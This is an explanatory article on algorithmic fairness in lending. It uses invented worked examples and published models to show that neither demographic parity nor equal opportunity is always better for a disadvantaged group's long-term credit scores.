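# Demographic parity and equal opportunity: why neither is always better for a disadvantaged group

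## The two fairness rules and the question of who benefits

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are two rules for keeping automated selection fair between groups. Selection means any yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a university place. Under demographic parity, an institution must select the same share of each group. Under equal opportunity, it must select the same share of the people in each group who would go on to succeed. Supporters of both rules mostly want to help the group that currently does worse.

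Suppose a bank lends to two groups, and members of group A tend to have lower credit scores than members of group B. If the bank seeks only profit, it rejects group A applicants more often. Either fairness rule will usually push it to lend more to group A. Some of the extra borrowers repay and their scores rise, but others default and their scores fall. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) analyzed this case mathematically in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* and found that either rule can raise or lower group A's average score. They also found that neither rule is always better for group A, because demographic parity harms the group in some settings where equal opportunity helps it, and the reverse happens in others.

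### One hundred applicants from each group

A score is a number that summarises how likely a person is to succeed if selected. For a loan, success means repaying within a fixed time, and the success probability, ρ, is the chance of that. Liu and colleagues assume that two people with the same score have the same ρ whichever group they belong to. The groups differ in their score distributions, meaning the share of each group found at each score. The figures below are invented and use only four possible scores to keep the arithmetic short.

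| Credit score | Success probability ρ | Group A applicants | Group A would repay | Group B applicants | Group B would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 60 | 54 |
| 660 | 70% | 30 | 21 | 20 | 14 |
| 580 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 500 | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| All | | 100 | 40 | 100 | 72 |

The bank knows that about 21 of the 30 people in group A with a score of 660 would repay, but it doesn't know which ones. The best it can do is set a threshold score and lend to everyone at or above it. (If that would mean too many loans, it can lend to a random fraction of the people exactly at the threshold.) Liu and colleagues proved that for any given number of loans, lending to the highest scorers first is best for both the bank and the group's average score, provided that the bank's return and the borrower's expected gain both rise with the score.

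Two quantities describe what a threshold does to a group. The selection rate, β, is the fraction of the group that the bank selects. The true positive rate is the fraction it selects among those members who would succeed. Write π(x) for the share of the group at score x, and τ(x) for the fraction of people at that score whom the bank selects. Then, summing over all scores,

β = Σ π(x) τ(x)

true positive rate = Σ π(x) ρ(x) τ(x) / Σ π(x) ρ(x)

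With a threshold of 660, for instance, the bank lends to 40 of the 100 people in group A, so β is 40%. It lends to 30 of the 40 people in the group who would repay, so the true positive rate is 75%.

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default. Its expected return on a loan is ρ − 4(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above 80%. A bank with no fairness rule therefore lends at a score of 740 but not below. Liu and colleagues call this profit-maximising policy MaxUtil and use it as their baseline. It sets the same threshold for both groups because the expected return depends only on the score. But the bank lends to 10% of group A and 60% of group B, with true positive rates of 22.5% and 75% respectively.

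Demographic parity is the condition β_A = β_B. Equal opportunity is the same equation with true positive rates in place of selection rates. Under either one the bank goes on maximising profit as far as the rule allows. Suppose that group A makes up a tenth of its customers. Cutting back on good loans to group B would then cost the bank more than making some bad loans to group A, so its cheapest way to comply with either rule is to leave group B's threshold at 740 and lower group A's. How far it has to lower it depends on the rule:

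- For demographic parity, the bank must lend to 60% of group A, which means a threshold of 580. Of the 60 borrowers, 36 repay and 24 default.
- For equal opportunity, it must reach 75% of group A's would-be repayers, and a threshold of 660 does that. Of the 40 borrowers, 30 repay and 10 default.

Per thousand customers, the bank makes 275 units with no rule, 260 under equal opportunity and 210 under demographic parity, so it would prefer equal opportunity of the two rules. For group A, the rules differ only in their treatment of the 20 people with a score of 580, who get loans under demographic parity but not under equal opportunity. Six of them would repay and 14 would default. Whether the group gains from those 20 loans depends on how much a repaid loan raises a score and how much a default lowers it, which Liu and colleagues draw as an "outcome curve". Demographic parity produces more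 lending to group A than equal opportunity does with these distributions, but the order can reverse with others.

The gap between the thresholds also appears in real credit data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, computed thresholds for four racial groups from a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Within each group, the equal opportunity threshold fell between the most profitable threshold and the one for demographic parity. Their "max profit" lender differs slightly from the baseline used here because it sets a separate threshold for each group, to exploit differences between groups in how often people with the same score repaid.

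Researchers often relax both rules. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) defines each as a gap between two groups that must stay below some small tolerance. It also notes that demographic parity is also called "statistical parity" and equal opportunity "treatment equality". Exact equality is simpler to reason about. Both the exact and relaxed versions will generally force the bank to set different thresholds for the two groups, which may be open to legal challenge.

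### Where the rules came from

Both ideas are older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the years after the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers in education and hiring tried to define unfair tests mathematically. In 1971 Darlington listed four possible criteria, one of which was that test scores should have no correlation with group membership, which is essentially demographic parity. He called it "starkly simple" and discussed it only briefly. Two years later Nancy Cole defined fair selection as equal true positive rates across groups, which is now called equal opportunity. The research mostly stopped after 1976. By Hutchinson and Mitchell's account, the field had several competing definitions and no clear way to decide when to prefer one over another.

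Parity came back as a constraint on learned classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes after training on past examples. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, worried that these examples could contain an unjustified link between group and outcome, either because past decisions were biased or because the records came from several sources that labelled people by different standards. A classifier trained on such data will learn the link. To protect people from flawed records, Calders and his colleagues looked for the most accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of group membership.

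Hardt and colleagues started from nearly the opposite position. Their rule needs a record of who actually succeeded, and they advise users to choose reliable outcomes. Given such a record, they wanted to protect people who would repay but are refused. They had two objections to demographic parity, both of which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, a bank can satisfy it while choosing carefully in group B and carelessly in group A, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, because the bank has little data on group A. Second, the rule can forbid a perfect decision. If the bank could tell exactly who would repay, it would lend to 40 people in group A and 72 in group B, which would break demographic parity. It would satisfy equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay would get a loan and the true positive rate would be 100%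 in both groups.

The second complaint seems to come down to the choice between the two starting points. It is decisive if the repayment record is sound, and much weaker if the record reflects past discrimination. The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because equal opportunity also allows careless selection. A bank that knew nothing about individuals in group A could still reach a true positive rate of 75% by lending to 75 of the 100 at random. On average 45 of those 75 would default, compared with 10 defaults if the bank used the scores. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit of the rule, since it moves the burden of poor prediction from the group to the company, which is the party able to improve its predictions. But the 45 people who default are also harmed, and the rule doesn't account for their loss. Hardt and colleagues offered the rule as a way to find problems that need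 a closer look, and did not regard satisfying it as proof of fairness.

### Decisions judged at one moment

To check either rule, an auditor needs to know each person's group and whether the bank selected them. For equal opportunity, the auditor also needs to know who repaid. Neither rule depends on what happens to borrowers after they repay or default. If the 24 defaulters in group A can't get credit for years afterwards, that doesn't change whether the bank met demographic parity when it made its decisions.

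People nonetheless expected the rules to do good over time. Liu and colleagues call this the conventional wisdom. They observe that the designers of such criteria clearly meant to protect disadvantaged groups but often lacked a rigorous argument that the criteria do so. In 1976, Petersen and Novick, two of the testing researchers whom Hutchinson and Mitchell discuss, had already argued that models built on group parity could legitimize the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted institutions to weigh the expected benefits of selection directly, including the social benefit of reducing disadvantage.

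The optimistic view had some basis. Economists had built models in which preferential selection brings later benefits. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which imposing demographic parity on a temporary labour market provably leads to an equitable long-run balance in the permanent one. That result, however, depends on specific assumptions about how labour markets work. Liu and colleagues studied a single round of decisions in a more general setting and found that the expected benefit depended on the circumstances. Later researchers have built on this warning. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) describe both rules as static constraints that may have negative long-term effects on disadvantaged people.

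### What makes group A "disadvantaged"

"Disadvantaged" has several meanings in this literature, and a result proved for one may not hold for the others. The simplest meaning is that group A has lower scores on average. A stricter one is that, wherever the bank sets the cut-off, a smaller share of group A than of group B scores above it. The invented table meets this stricter definition. At a cut-off of 740, 10% of group A and 60% of group B score above it. The shares are 40% and 80% at 660, and 60% and 90% at 580.

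Most of the 2018 results use a different meaning: a profit-maximising bank selects a smaller fraction of group A than of group B. Liu and colleagues sometimes also assume that group A's average score would fall if the bank selected group A at the rate it would freely choose for group B. In the table, this would mean that lending to 60% of group A lowers the group's average score.

Group A is also often the smaller population. Liu and colleagues treat a small share of the whole, written g_A, as a disadvantage in its own right, because the bank weights its profit from each group by the group's size. When group A is a tenth of the customers, as assumed above, the bank meets demographic parity by lending to 60% of each group, because that rate suits group B. If group A were half of the customers, the losses at a score of 580 would outweigh the profit from group B, and the bank would lend to no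 more than 40% of either group.

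## How a selection rate becomes gain or harm for a group

To turn loans like the 20 extra ones under demographic parity into a gain or loss for group A, Liu and colleagues use about the simplest model possible. A repaid loan changes the borrower's score by a fixed amount c+, which is positive, and a default changes it by c−, which is negative. A borrower with success probability ρ can then expect a score change of

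Δ = c+ρ + c−(1 − ρ)

Anyone the bank turns down keeps the same score. The result for the group is the sum of Δ over the people selected, divided by the size of the group. With π(x) and τ(x) as before, the group's average score μ changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set c+ to 75 and c− to −150, on a scale from 300 to 850. They chose these values rather than estimating them from borrowers' histories. With these values, Δ = 225ρ − 150.

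Liu and colleagues also apply the model beyond credit scores, to college admissions, where success might mean graduating and Δ is the effect of admission on a student's later prospects. They acknowledge that a single number is less likely to capture everything relevant about a student than about a borrower.

### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank starts with no loans to group A and slowly raises the selection rate β. It lends to the highest scorers first, so each new borrower comes from the marginal score, the highest score at which someone still has no loan. If the bank raises β by a small amount ε, it lends to an additional fraction ε of the group, all at the marginal score, and the group's average changes by ε times Δ at that score. The slope of the outcome curve at β is therefore Δ at the marginal score.

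As β rises, the marginal score never increases. If Δ rises with the score, the curve's slope never increases either, so the curve is concave. This means that once extra lending starts to lower the group's average, still more lending can't raise it.

For group A in the invented table, the curve has four straight pieces, one for each score:

| Score | Expected change Δ per borrower | Share of group A | Selection rate with everyone at this score included | Change in group A's average |
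|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 | +52.5 | 10% | 10% | +5.25 |
| 660 | +7.5 | 30% | 40% | +7.5 |
| 580 | −82.5 | 20% | 60% | −9 |
| 500 | −127.5 | 40% | 100% | −60 |

The 40% rate under equal opportunity is at the top of the curve. At the 60% rate under demographic parity, the group's average falls by 9 points, so the 20 extra loans harm the group here.

The same selection rate can raise one group's average score and lower another's. Lending to 60% of group B raises its average by 31.5 points, because all 60 borrowers have a score of 740. If s is the success rate among the people selected, the formula for Δμ reduces to β(225s − 150), so a group's average falls exactly when fewer than two-thirds of its borrowers repay. At a selection rate of 60%, 54 of the 60 borrowers in group B repay, but only 36 of the 60 in group A do, so group A's average falls.

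### Active harm and relative harm

Liu and colleagues call a fall in a group's average score active harm. They also compare each policy with the profit-maximising baseline. A policy that leaves the group worse off than profit maximisation would is a relative harm, even if the group's average goes up, and one that leaves it better off is a relative improvement. Four selection rates mark the boundaries:

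- β^MaxUtil is the profit-maximising rate, 10% for group A in the example.
- β* is the best rate for the group, at the top of the curve. Here it is 40%.
- β̄ is the rate beyond the top at which the group's result has dropped back to its level under profit maximisation. Here that level is +5.25, and the curve returns to it at about 42.7%.
- β_0 is the harm threshold, where the group's average is back to its starting value. Here it is about 49.1%.

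A rule can therefore do relative harm by selecting too few people as well as too many. If it selects fewer than 10% of group A, the group's average rises by less than the 5.25 points it would gain under profit maximisation with no fairness rule. Between 10% and 42.7%, the average rises by more than 5.25 points. Between 42.7% and 49.1%, it still rises, but by less than 5.25 points, and above 49.1% it falls.

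In this example, raising the selection rate by less than three percentage points past the top of the curve eliminates the whole advantage over profit maximisation. The margin is this small partly because the table jumps from a success probability of 70% straight to 30%. With a smoother distribution, the curve would be flatter near its top.

Some groups have no harm threshold. If the bank lent to everyone in group B, 72 of 100 would repay and the group's average would still rise by 12 points. If every member of a group has a negative Δ, the group's curve falls from the start, its best selection rate is zero, and any rule that makes the bank lend to it lowers its average.

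### Why profit maximisation does no active harm

To guarantee that the profit-maximising rate lies on the rising side of the curve, Liu and colleagues also assume that the institution is more cautious than the applicant needs to be. A bank's expected return on a loan at score x is u(x) = u+ρ + u−(1 − ρ), where u+ is its profit on a repaid loan and u− its (negative) return on a default. They assume that Δ(x) is positive wherever u(x) is positive, because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

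Their Proposition 3.1 follows in a few steps. A bank with no fairness rule makes money on loans where u(x) is positive and has no reason to lend anywhere else. By the assumption, Δ(x) is positive for each of these borrowers. The change in the group's average is then a sum of terms π(x)τ(x)Δ(x), none of them negative, so it can't be below zero. It also can't exceed the top of the curve, by definition. Hence

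0 ≤ Δμ^MaxUtil ≤ Δμ*

where Δμ* is the change at the best rate. The proof uses nothing about the score distribution, so it covers group A and group B alike.

(The cap on scores is a minor exception. Someone already at 850 can't gain from repaying and has a small chance of defaulting, so Δ there is slightly below zero. Liu and colleagues mention adjusting the formula at the ends of the scale. The effect should be small, since people with top scores rarely default.)

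The proof depends almost entirely on the caution assumption. Suppose a different lender loses only 0.4 on a default for every 1 it earns on a repaid loan, perhaps because it holds collateral. It makes money on anyone with a success probability above about 29%, so it lends to everyone in group A with a score of 580 or more. This lowers the group's average score by 9 points, the same drop as under demographic parity, even though no fairness rule is in force. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use the same model and call people "extractive candidates" if the lender profits from them while their scores fall on average. Under the caution assumption, there are none. That seems reasonable for an ordinary bank loan, but much less so for a lender that collects high fees before most of its borrowers default.

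An institution may not see the problem in its own figures. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates an extreme case in which repaying adds nothing to a borrower's score and a default takes off 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants, and that group's average chance of repaying fell. Yet the lender seemed to improve when judged by the accuracy of its decisions on the changed population, because people it had approved had defaulted and lost points, so rejecting them was now more often correct.

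Even where the assumption holds, a policy that avoids active harm can still widen the gap between groups. In the invented example, profit maximisation raises group A's average by 5.25 points and group B's by 31.5, so the gap between the two averages grows from 96 points to about 122. Liu and colleagues recognise this, and in their model the harm of a denied opportunity appears as a growing disparity between groups. Jabbari and Wang measure fairness by the gap between the averages after selection. By that measure, all three policies make things worse in the example, because the gap also grows by 24 points under equal opportunity and by 40.5 under demographic parity.

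### The people between the two break-even points

For a borrower, a loan breaks even when Δ = 0, which gives

ρ = −c− / (c+ − c−) = 150/225 = 2/3

For the bank, the same calculation with u in place of Δ gives

ρ = −u− / (u+ − u−) = 4/5

which is the 80% found earlier. When both formulas are linear like this, the caution assumption amounts to a comparison of two ratios. A default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns it, and costs the borrower only twice what a repayment gains, so the bank stops lending while borrowers at the margin still gain on average.

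A fairness rule can improve on profit maximisation only by lending to people with a success probability between 2/3 and 4/5. Everyone above this band already has a loan, and everyone below it loses on average from getting one. In group A, the band consists of the 30 people with a score of 660. A loan to one of them loses the bank half a unit on average, so it won't lend to them voluntarily, but it raises the borrower's score by an average of 7.5 points. Jabbari and Wang call them "investment candidates". Under both equal opportunity and demographic parity, the bank lent to the whole band, but under demographic parity it also lent to 20 people below it.

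Group B also has 20 people with a score of 660. They would gain just as much from a loan, but they don't get one under either rule here.

The width of the band between the borrower's break-even point and the bank's depends on what each stands to gain or lose. Liu and colleagues also ran their experiments with a bank that loses 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 91%, which makes the band much wider. Valdrighi and colleagues varied the borrower's gain. A default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150, so a loan left the score unchanged on average when the chance of repaying was 80%, 67% or 50%, respectively. Their bank lost 5 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it broke even at about 83%. With the smallest reward, the band runs only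 from 80% to about 83%, so a fairness rule can help hardly anyone.

This also suggests why a mild version of a rule can be safer than the full one. Valdrighi and colleagues consider a lender that minimises a weighted sum of its own losses and the unfairness between groups. A small weight on fairness moves the disadvantaged group's threshold to just below the lender's break-even point. If the borrower's break-even point is lower still, the newly approved people gain on average. A larger weight can move the threshold below the borrower's break-even point too, and the lender cannot detect this from the model because neither its losses nor the unfairness measure includes Δ.

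### If rejection has a cost

The analysis so far assumes that a rejected applicant loses nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a refusal may lower a real credit score, but they regard the effect as small compared with that of a default. But the effect of repeated refusals could add up. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on simulating long-term fairness, gives a lending example in which a rejected applicant tries other lenders. Each one makes a "hard inquiry", a formal credit check that lowers the score a little further.

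A second footnote in the 2018 paper shows how to include this. Let Δ_p(x) be the expected change for someone the bank selects and Δ_n(x) the expected change for someone it rejects. Then

Δμ = Σ π(x) [τ(x)Δ_p(x) + (1 − τ(x))Δ_n(x)]

which rearranges to

Δμ = Σ π(x)Δ_n(x) + Σ π(x)τ(x)[Δ_p(x) − Δ_n(x)]

The first sum is what the group would lose if the bank rejected everyone, and it is the same under every policy. The second is the earlier sum with Δ_p − Δ_n in place of Δ. If that difference rises with the score, the outcome curve stays concave but starts from a lower point. Liu and colleagues state that all their results still hold, as long as profit maximisation still doesn't lower the group's average.

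That proviso is easy to break. Valdrighi and colleagues take 50 points off for each rejection in most of their simulations. The same deduction changes the invented example as follows:

| Policy | Selection rate for group A | Change in average, rejection free | Change in average, rejection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 10% | +5.25 | −39.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | +7.5 | −22.5 |
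| Demographic parity | 60% | −9 | −29 |

Equal opportunity is still the best of the three, but profit maximisation is now the worst because it rejects 90 people out of 100. Its result falls below zero when each rejection loses a person about 6 points, and below demographic parity's when the loss is more than 28.5 points. A loss of 50 points is a third of the penalty for a default, which seems high for a refused loan. It might be reasonable, or even low, when people can't get what they were refused elsewhere. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a medical treatment that does no damage when it fails, while patients who are refused it get worse. Every additional selection then helps, so there is no harm threshold.

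### One round, and an average

Liu and colleagues justify modeling only one round of selection by arguing that the designers of a selection system usually know when it will next be reviewed, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the selection policy. The model can be run again on the new scores, as later researchers have done.

The reliance on averages seems to me a more serious limitation, or at least one that is harder to fix, because it concerns what counts as a benefit. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes the credit score in this model as a proxy for financial well-being, and the group's average as the test of a good policy. Borrowers with a score of 660 gain 7.5 points on average, but of the 30 in group A, 21 gain 75 points and nine lose 150. Equal opportunity beats profit maximisation by 2.25 points on the group's average, but it also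 leads to those nine defaults. The average also treats a rise from 500 to 575 as equal to one from 740 to 815, though the first borrower may still be unable to get a loan anywhere.

Liu and colleagues suggest studying variance and individual outcomes in future work. Jabbari and Wang likewise concede that a measure based on group averages doesn't ensure fairness to individuals and can hide bad results for a subgroup.

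Part of this can be fixed within the model, since Liu and colleagues note that many of their results still hold if Δ is a change in well-being instead of score. Someone who thinks a default does more damage than the lost points suggest can make c− more negative. That choice can change the conclusions. If a default hurts the borrower four times as much as a repayment helps, instead of twice as much, the borrower's break-even point rises from 2/3 to 4/5. The bank's break-even point is also 4/5, so there is no longer a band of people whom a fairness rule could help.

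## How each rule sets the disadvantaged group's selection rate

A bank can satisfy demographic parity by lending to nobody, by lending to everyone, or by following any policy in between that selects both groups at the same rate. Equal opportunity allows an equally wide range of selection rates. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) discussed the risk scores that judges use when deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They pointed out that many decision rules satisfy any given definition of fairness, so policymakers still have to choose among them. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues assumed that policymakers would choose the rule with the best balance between crimes prevented and people detained.

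In Liu and colleagues' model, the rule ties group A's selection rate to group B's, and the bank chooses the most profitable pair of rates that the rule allows. Group A's place on its outcome curve therefore depends partly on facts about group B, including group B's share of the bank's customers.

### Why the bank ranks people by score

In the invented example, the bank's expected return u on a loan is +0.5 at a score of 740, −0.5 at 660, −2.5 at 580 and −3.5 at 500. Suppose the bank has fixed a selection rate for group A, and within that group it lends to someone with a score of 580 while refusing someone with 660. If it swaps the two, the selection rate stays the same and the expected loss on that loan falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The bank can keep swapping until nobody in the group with a loan has a lower score than anybody without one, which is a threshold policy. This argument assumes only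 that u rises with the score, and it applies to both profit maximisation and demographic parity.

Under equal opportunity, the bank can't swap borrowers one for one, because that would change the true positive rate. It has to exchange groups with the same expected number of repayers. For example, the bank can expect 2.1 repayers from either seven borrowers with a score of 580 or three with a score of 660. Replacing the seven with the three keeps the true positive rate the same and cuts the expected loss from 17.5 units to 1.5. So the bank should rank people by their return per expected repayer, u/ρ. This ranking matches the score order only if u/ρ also rises with the score, which is the extra condition in Liu and colleagues' Proposition 5.2.

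For ordinary loans the condition is automatic. With the linear formula for the bank's return,

u/ρ = (u+ − u−) + u−/ρ

and since u− is negative, the right-hand side always rises with ρ. The condition can fail if the bank's terms vary with the score. Suppose the bank charges its safest customers less interest, so that it expects to earn 0.52 from someone with a 99% chance of repaying and 0.50 from someone with a 90% chance. The return still rises with the score, but the return per expected repayer falls from about 0.56 to 0.53. If equal opportunity then forced the bank to reduce group B's true positive rate, it would lose the least money by turning away the safest applicants first.

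Some other fairness rules can lead an institution to select the people least likely to succeed. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied a broad class of rules that compare the average benefit each group's members get from the decisions. They proved that the best trade-offs between fairness and the institution's return always use a separate threshold for each group, but that the threshold can be a ceiling, with only the people below it selected. In their example, selection is worth +1 to a person who succeeds and −1 to a person who fails, and the rule aims to equalise the average benefit. Over most of the range of trade-offs, the institution did best by selecting from the bottom of the better-placed group. The people most likely to succeed contribute most to that group's average benefit, so rejecting them lowers it with the smallest loss of return. *On the Societal Impact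 of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar effect for a rule that equalises the success rate among the people selected. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity has this problem in the lending model.

An algorithm can effectively apply separate thresholds to different groups even without access to group membership. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing fairness method on United States census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The method had no access to group membership when making decisions. In one solution with only a small gap between the groups' selection rates, its decisions roughly matched a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other. This can happen when other features correlate closely enough with group membership. Wilms and Heitz regard the result as anecdotal, though they expect other methods to behave the same way.

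### A line and a curve

With threshold policies, the bank's selection rates for groups A and B fully describe what it does. We can plot each policy as a point in a square, with group A's rate on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. The profit-maximising policy is the point (10%, 60%). Profit falls in every direction from there because the bank's profit from each group is a concave function of that group's selection rate, for the same reason that the outcome curve is concave.

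Demographic parity restricts the bank to the 45-degree line from the bottom left corner of the square to the top right. Equal opportunity restricts it to a curve between the same two corners. To find the curve, let T_A(β) be group A's true positive rate when the bank selects a fraction β of the group, and define T_B in the same way. The transfer function

G(β) = T_B⁻¹(T_A(β))

takes a selection rate in group A and returns the selection rate in group B that has the same true positive rate. If the bank lends to 10% of group A, for example, it reaches 9 of the 40 people who would repay, or 22.5%. In group B, 22.5% of the 72 repayers is 16.2 people, and at a score of 740 it takes 18 loans to reach them. So G(10%) is 18%. Some other points on the curve are:

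| Selection rate in group A | True positive rate in both groups | Selection rate in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 90% | 75.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts steeper than the 45-degree line because group A has fewer repayers. Nine repayers are 22.5% of group A's total but only 12.5% of group B's, so the bank must lend to more people in group B to reach the same share of its repayers. With these distributions, the curve stays above the line until group A's rate reaches about 83%, then runs slightly below it until the top corner. For example, a rate of 90% in group A corresponds to about 87% in group B.

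The profit-maximising point is above both the line and the curve. To comply with either rule, the bank can move right by lending more to group A, down by lending less to group B, or both. If it only lends more to group A, that group's rate rises to 60% under demographic parity and 40% under equal opportunity. If it only lends less to group B, group A's rate stays at 10% under both rules. The most profitable point that complies is always between these extremes, because below this range the bank would profit from lending more to both groups, and above it the extra loans to both groups would lose money.

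### Where the bank stops under demographic parity

Suppose the bank complies with demographic parity at some rate β and considers raising it slightly, by ε. It then makes extra loans to a fraction ε of each group, all at that group's marginal score. Write u_A(β) and u_B(β) for the bank's expected return on those marginal loans. Averaged over all of the bank's customers, its profit changes by

ε [g_A u_A(β) + g_B u_B(β)]

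The bank keeps raising the rate while the bracket is positive. If the score distributions are smooth, it stops where

g_A u_A(β) + g_B u_B(β) = 0

This is Theorem 6.1. It uses inequalities because, with a limited number of possible scores, the sum can jump from positive to negative without being zero. If the sum is zero over a range of rates, every rate in that range is equally profitable.

At the stopping point, the bank loses money on the marginal loan to group A and makes money on the marginal loan to group B. It accepts the loss because, under parity, refusing loans to group A would mean refusing loans to group B too. When group A is a tenth of the customers, each extra loan to group A comes with nine to group B, so the bank will tolerate a loss on the group A loan of up to nine times what it earns on each group B loan.

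In the invented example, group A is a tenth of the population. Between selection rates of 10% and 40%, the marginal scores are 660 in group A and 740 in group B, and the bracket is +0.4. Between 40% and 60%, the bracket is still positive, at +0.2, even though the marginal score in group A falls to 580. Above 60%, the marginal scores are 500 in group A and 660 in group B. Both marginal loans lose money and the bracket drops to −0.8, so the bank stops at 60%.

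A smoother case shows the condition holding exactly. Suppose that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0.5 and 1 in group B, and the bank has the same returns as before. With no fairness rule it lends to 20% of group A and 40% of group B. Under demographic parity, the marginal borrowers at rate β have success probabilities of 1 − β and 1 − β/2, and the condition gives

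β = 0.4 / (1 + g_A)

If group A makes up a fifth of the customers, β is one-third. The bank then loses two-thirds of a unit on the marginal loan to group A and earns a sixth of a unit on each of the four accompanying loans to group B. As group A's share shrinks towards zero, the common rate rises towards 40%, the rate the bank would freely choose for group B. As the share grows towards 100%, the common rate falls towards 20%, the rate the bank would freely choose for group A.

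With the earlier values for score changes, group A's average score rises most when the bank lends to exactly a third of the group. At every selection rate from 20% to 40%, it rises at least as much as under profit maximisation, so demographic parity can't harm this group at any share.

### Where it stops under equal opportunity

Equal opportunity works in the same way, but the bank now raises both true positive rates together. An extra loan raises a group's true positive rate by more if the borrower is likely to repay, and by less if the group already contains many repayers. Let ρ̄_A be the average success probability in group A, which is 0.40 in the example, and let ρ̄_B be the average in group B, which is 0.72. Define the weight of a loan in group A as

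w_A = ρ / ρ̄_A

and w_B similarly. Raising group A's true positive rate by ε means lending to a further fraction ε/w_A of the group, so the bank stops where

g_A u_A/w_A + g_B u_B/w_B = 0

with each return and weight taken at the group's marginal score. This is Theorem 6.2, again in its smooth form. Group B's marginal score here is the one at a selection rate of G(β), because that is the rate that matches β in group A.

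If group A makes up a tenth of the customers, the sum is about +0.33 when the common true positive rate is between 22.5% and 75%. Above 75%, both marginal loans lose money and the sum is about −0.80. The bank therefore stops at 75% and lends to 40% of group A and 60% of group B.

Writing out the weights shows what has taken the place of group size:

(g_A ρ̄_A) u_A/ρ_A + (g_B ρ̄_B) u_B/ρ_B = 0

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the success probabilities at the two marginal scores. The quantity g_A ρ̄_A is the share of all customers who both belong to group A and would repay. In the example this is 4%, compared with 64.8% for group B. Group B outnumbers group A by nine to one among customers in general, and by about sixteen to one among those who would repay.

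Both conditions work as if the bank received a bonus for each loan to group A and paid a fee for each loan to group B. Under demographic parity, the bonus or fee is the same for every member of a group, and its size is inversely proportional to the group's share of the customers. In the example, a bonus of 3 units and a fee of a third of a unit produce exactly the bank's choice. The bonus raises the value of a loan to a group A borrower with a score of 580 from −2.5 to +0.5, so the bank makes the loan. The bank still rejects group A borrowers with a score of 500, because a loan to them is worth −0.5 even with the bonus. Under equal opportunity, the bonus and the fee are proportional to the borrower's chance of repaying, so a borrower with a score of 580 brings a third of the bonus that a borrower with a score of 740 does.

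Research on classifiers judged by accuracy has found the same dependence on group size. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap in selection rates within a chosen limit. This classifier again uses a separate threshold for each group, and how far each threshold moves depends on the group's size, because smaller movements preserve more accuracy. The corresponding formulas in *FairRR* (2024) use a group's share of the population for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, they use the share of the population who are in the group and succeed, as in the lending model.

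### The cut-off share

The condition for demographic parity can also be solved for group A's share of the customers. Take any selection rate β between the bank's profit-maximising rates for the two groups, so that u_A is negative and u_B is positive. The bank will go beyond β if

g_A u_A + (1 − g_A) u_B > 0

which rearranges to

g_A < g_0 = 1 / (1 − u_A/u_B)

If β is group A's harm threshold, about 49.1%, the marginal scores are 580 in group A and 740 in group B. Then u_A/u_B is −2.5/0.5 = −5, and g_0 is 1/6. If group A makes up less than one-sixth of customers, demographic parity leads the bank to lend to group A at a rate above the harm threshold, and the group's average score falls.

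For equal opportunity, the formula is the same with u_A/w_A and u_B/w_B in place of u_A and u_B. The results for the whole range of shares in the invented example are:

| Group A's share of customers | Rates under demographic parity (A, B) | Change in A's average | Rates under equal opportunity (A, B) | Change in A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 60%, 60% | −9 | 40%, 60% | +7.5 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 40%, 40% | +7.5 | 40%, 60% | +7.5 |
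| 1/2 to 7/12 | 10%, 10% | +5.25 | 40%, 60% | +7.5 |
| Above 7/12 | 10%, 10% | +5.25 | 10%, 18% | +5.25 |

When the share is exactly one half, the bank makes the same profit under demographic parity at any common rate from 10% to 40%. Above one half, it meets the rule by leaving group A's loans unchanged and denying loans to five out of six group B borrowers who would otherwise have received them.

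### When a rule helps and when it selects too many

Corollary 3.2 in the 2018 paper gives conditions under which each rule makes group A better off than profit maximisation does. For demographic parity, the proof uses two target selection rates, one just above group A's profit-maximising rate and one just below β̄, the rate at which the advantage over profit maximisation disappears. Each target has its own cut-off for group A's share of the population. The cut-off is smaller at the higher target because the marginal loan to group A loses more and the marginal loan to group B earns less. If group A's share is between the two cut-offs, the selection rate is between the two targets, and the group gains. In the table, this range is 1/6 to 1/2.

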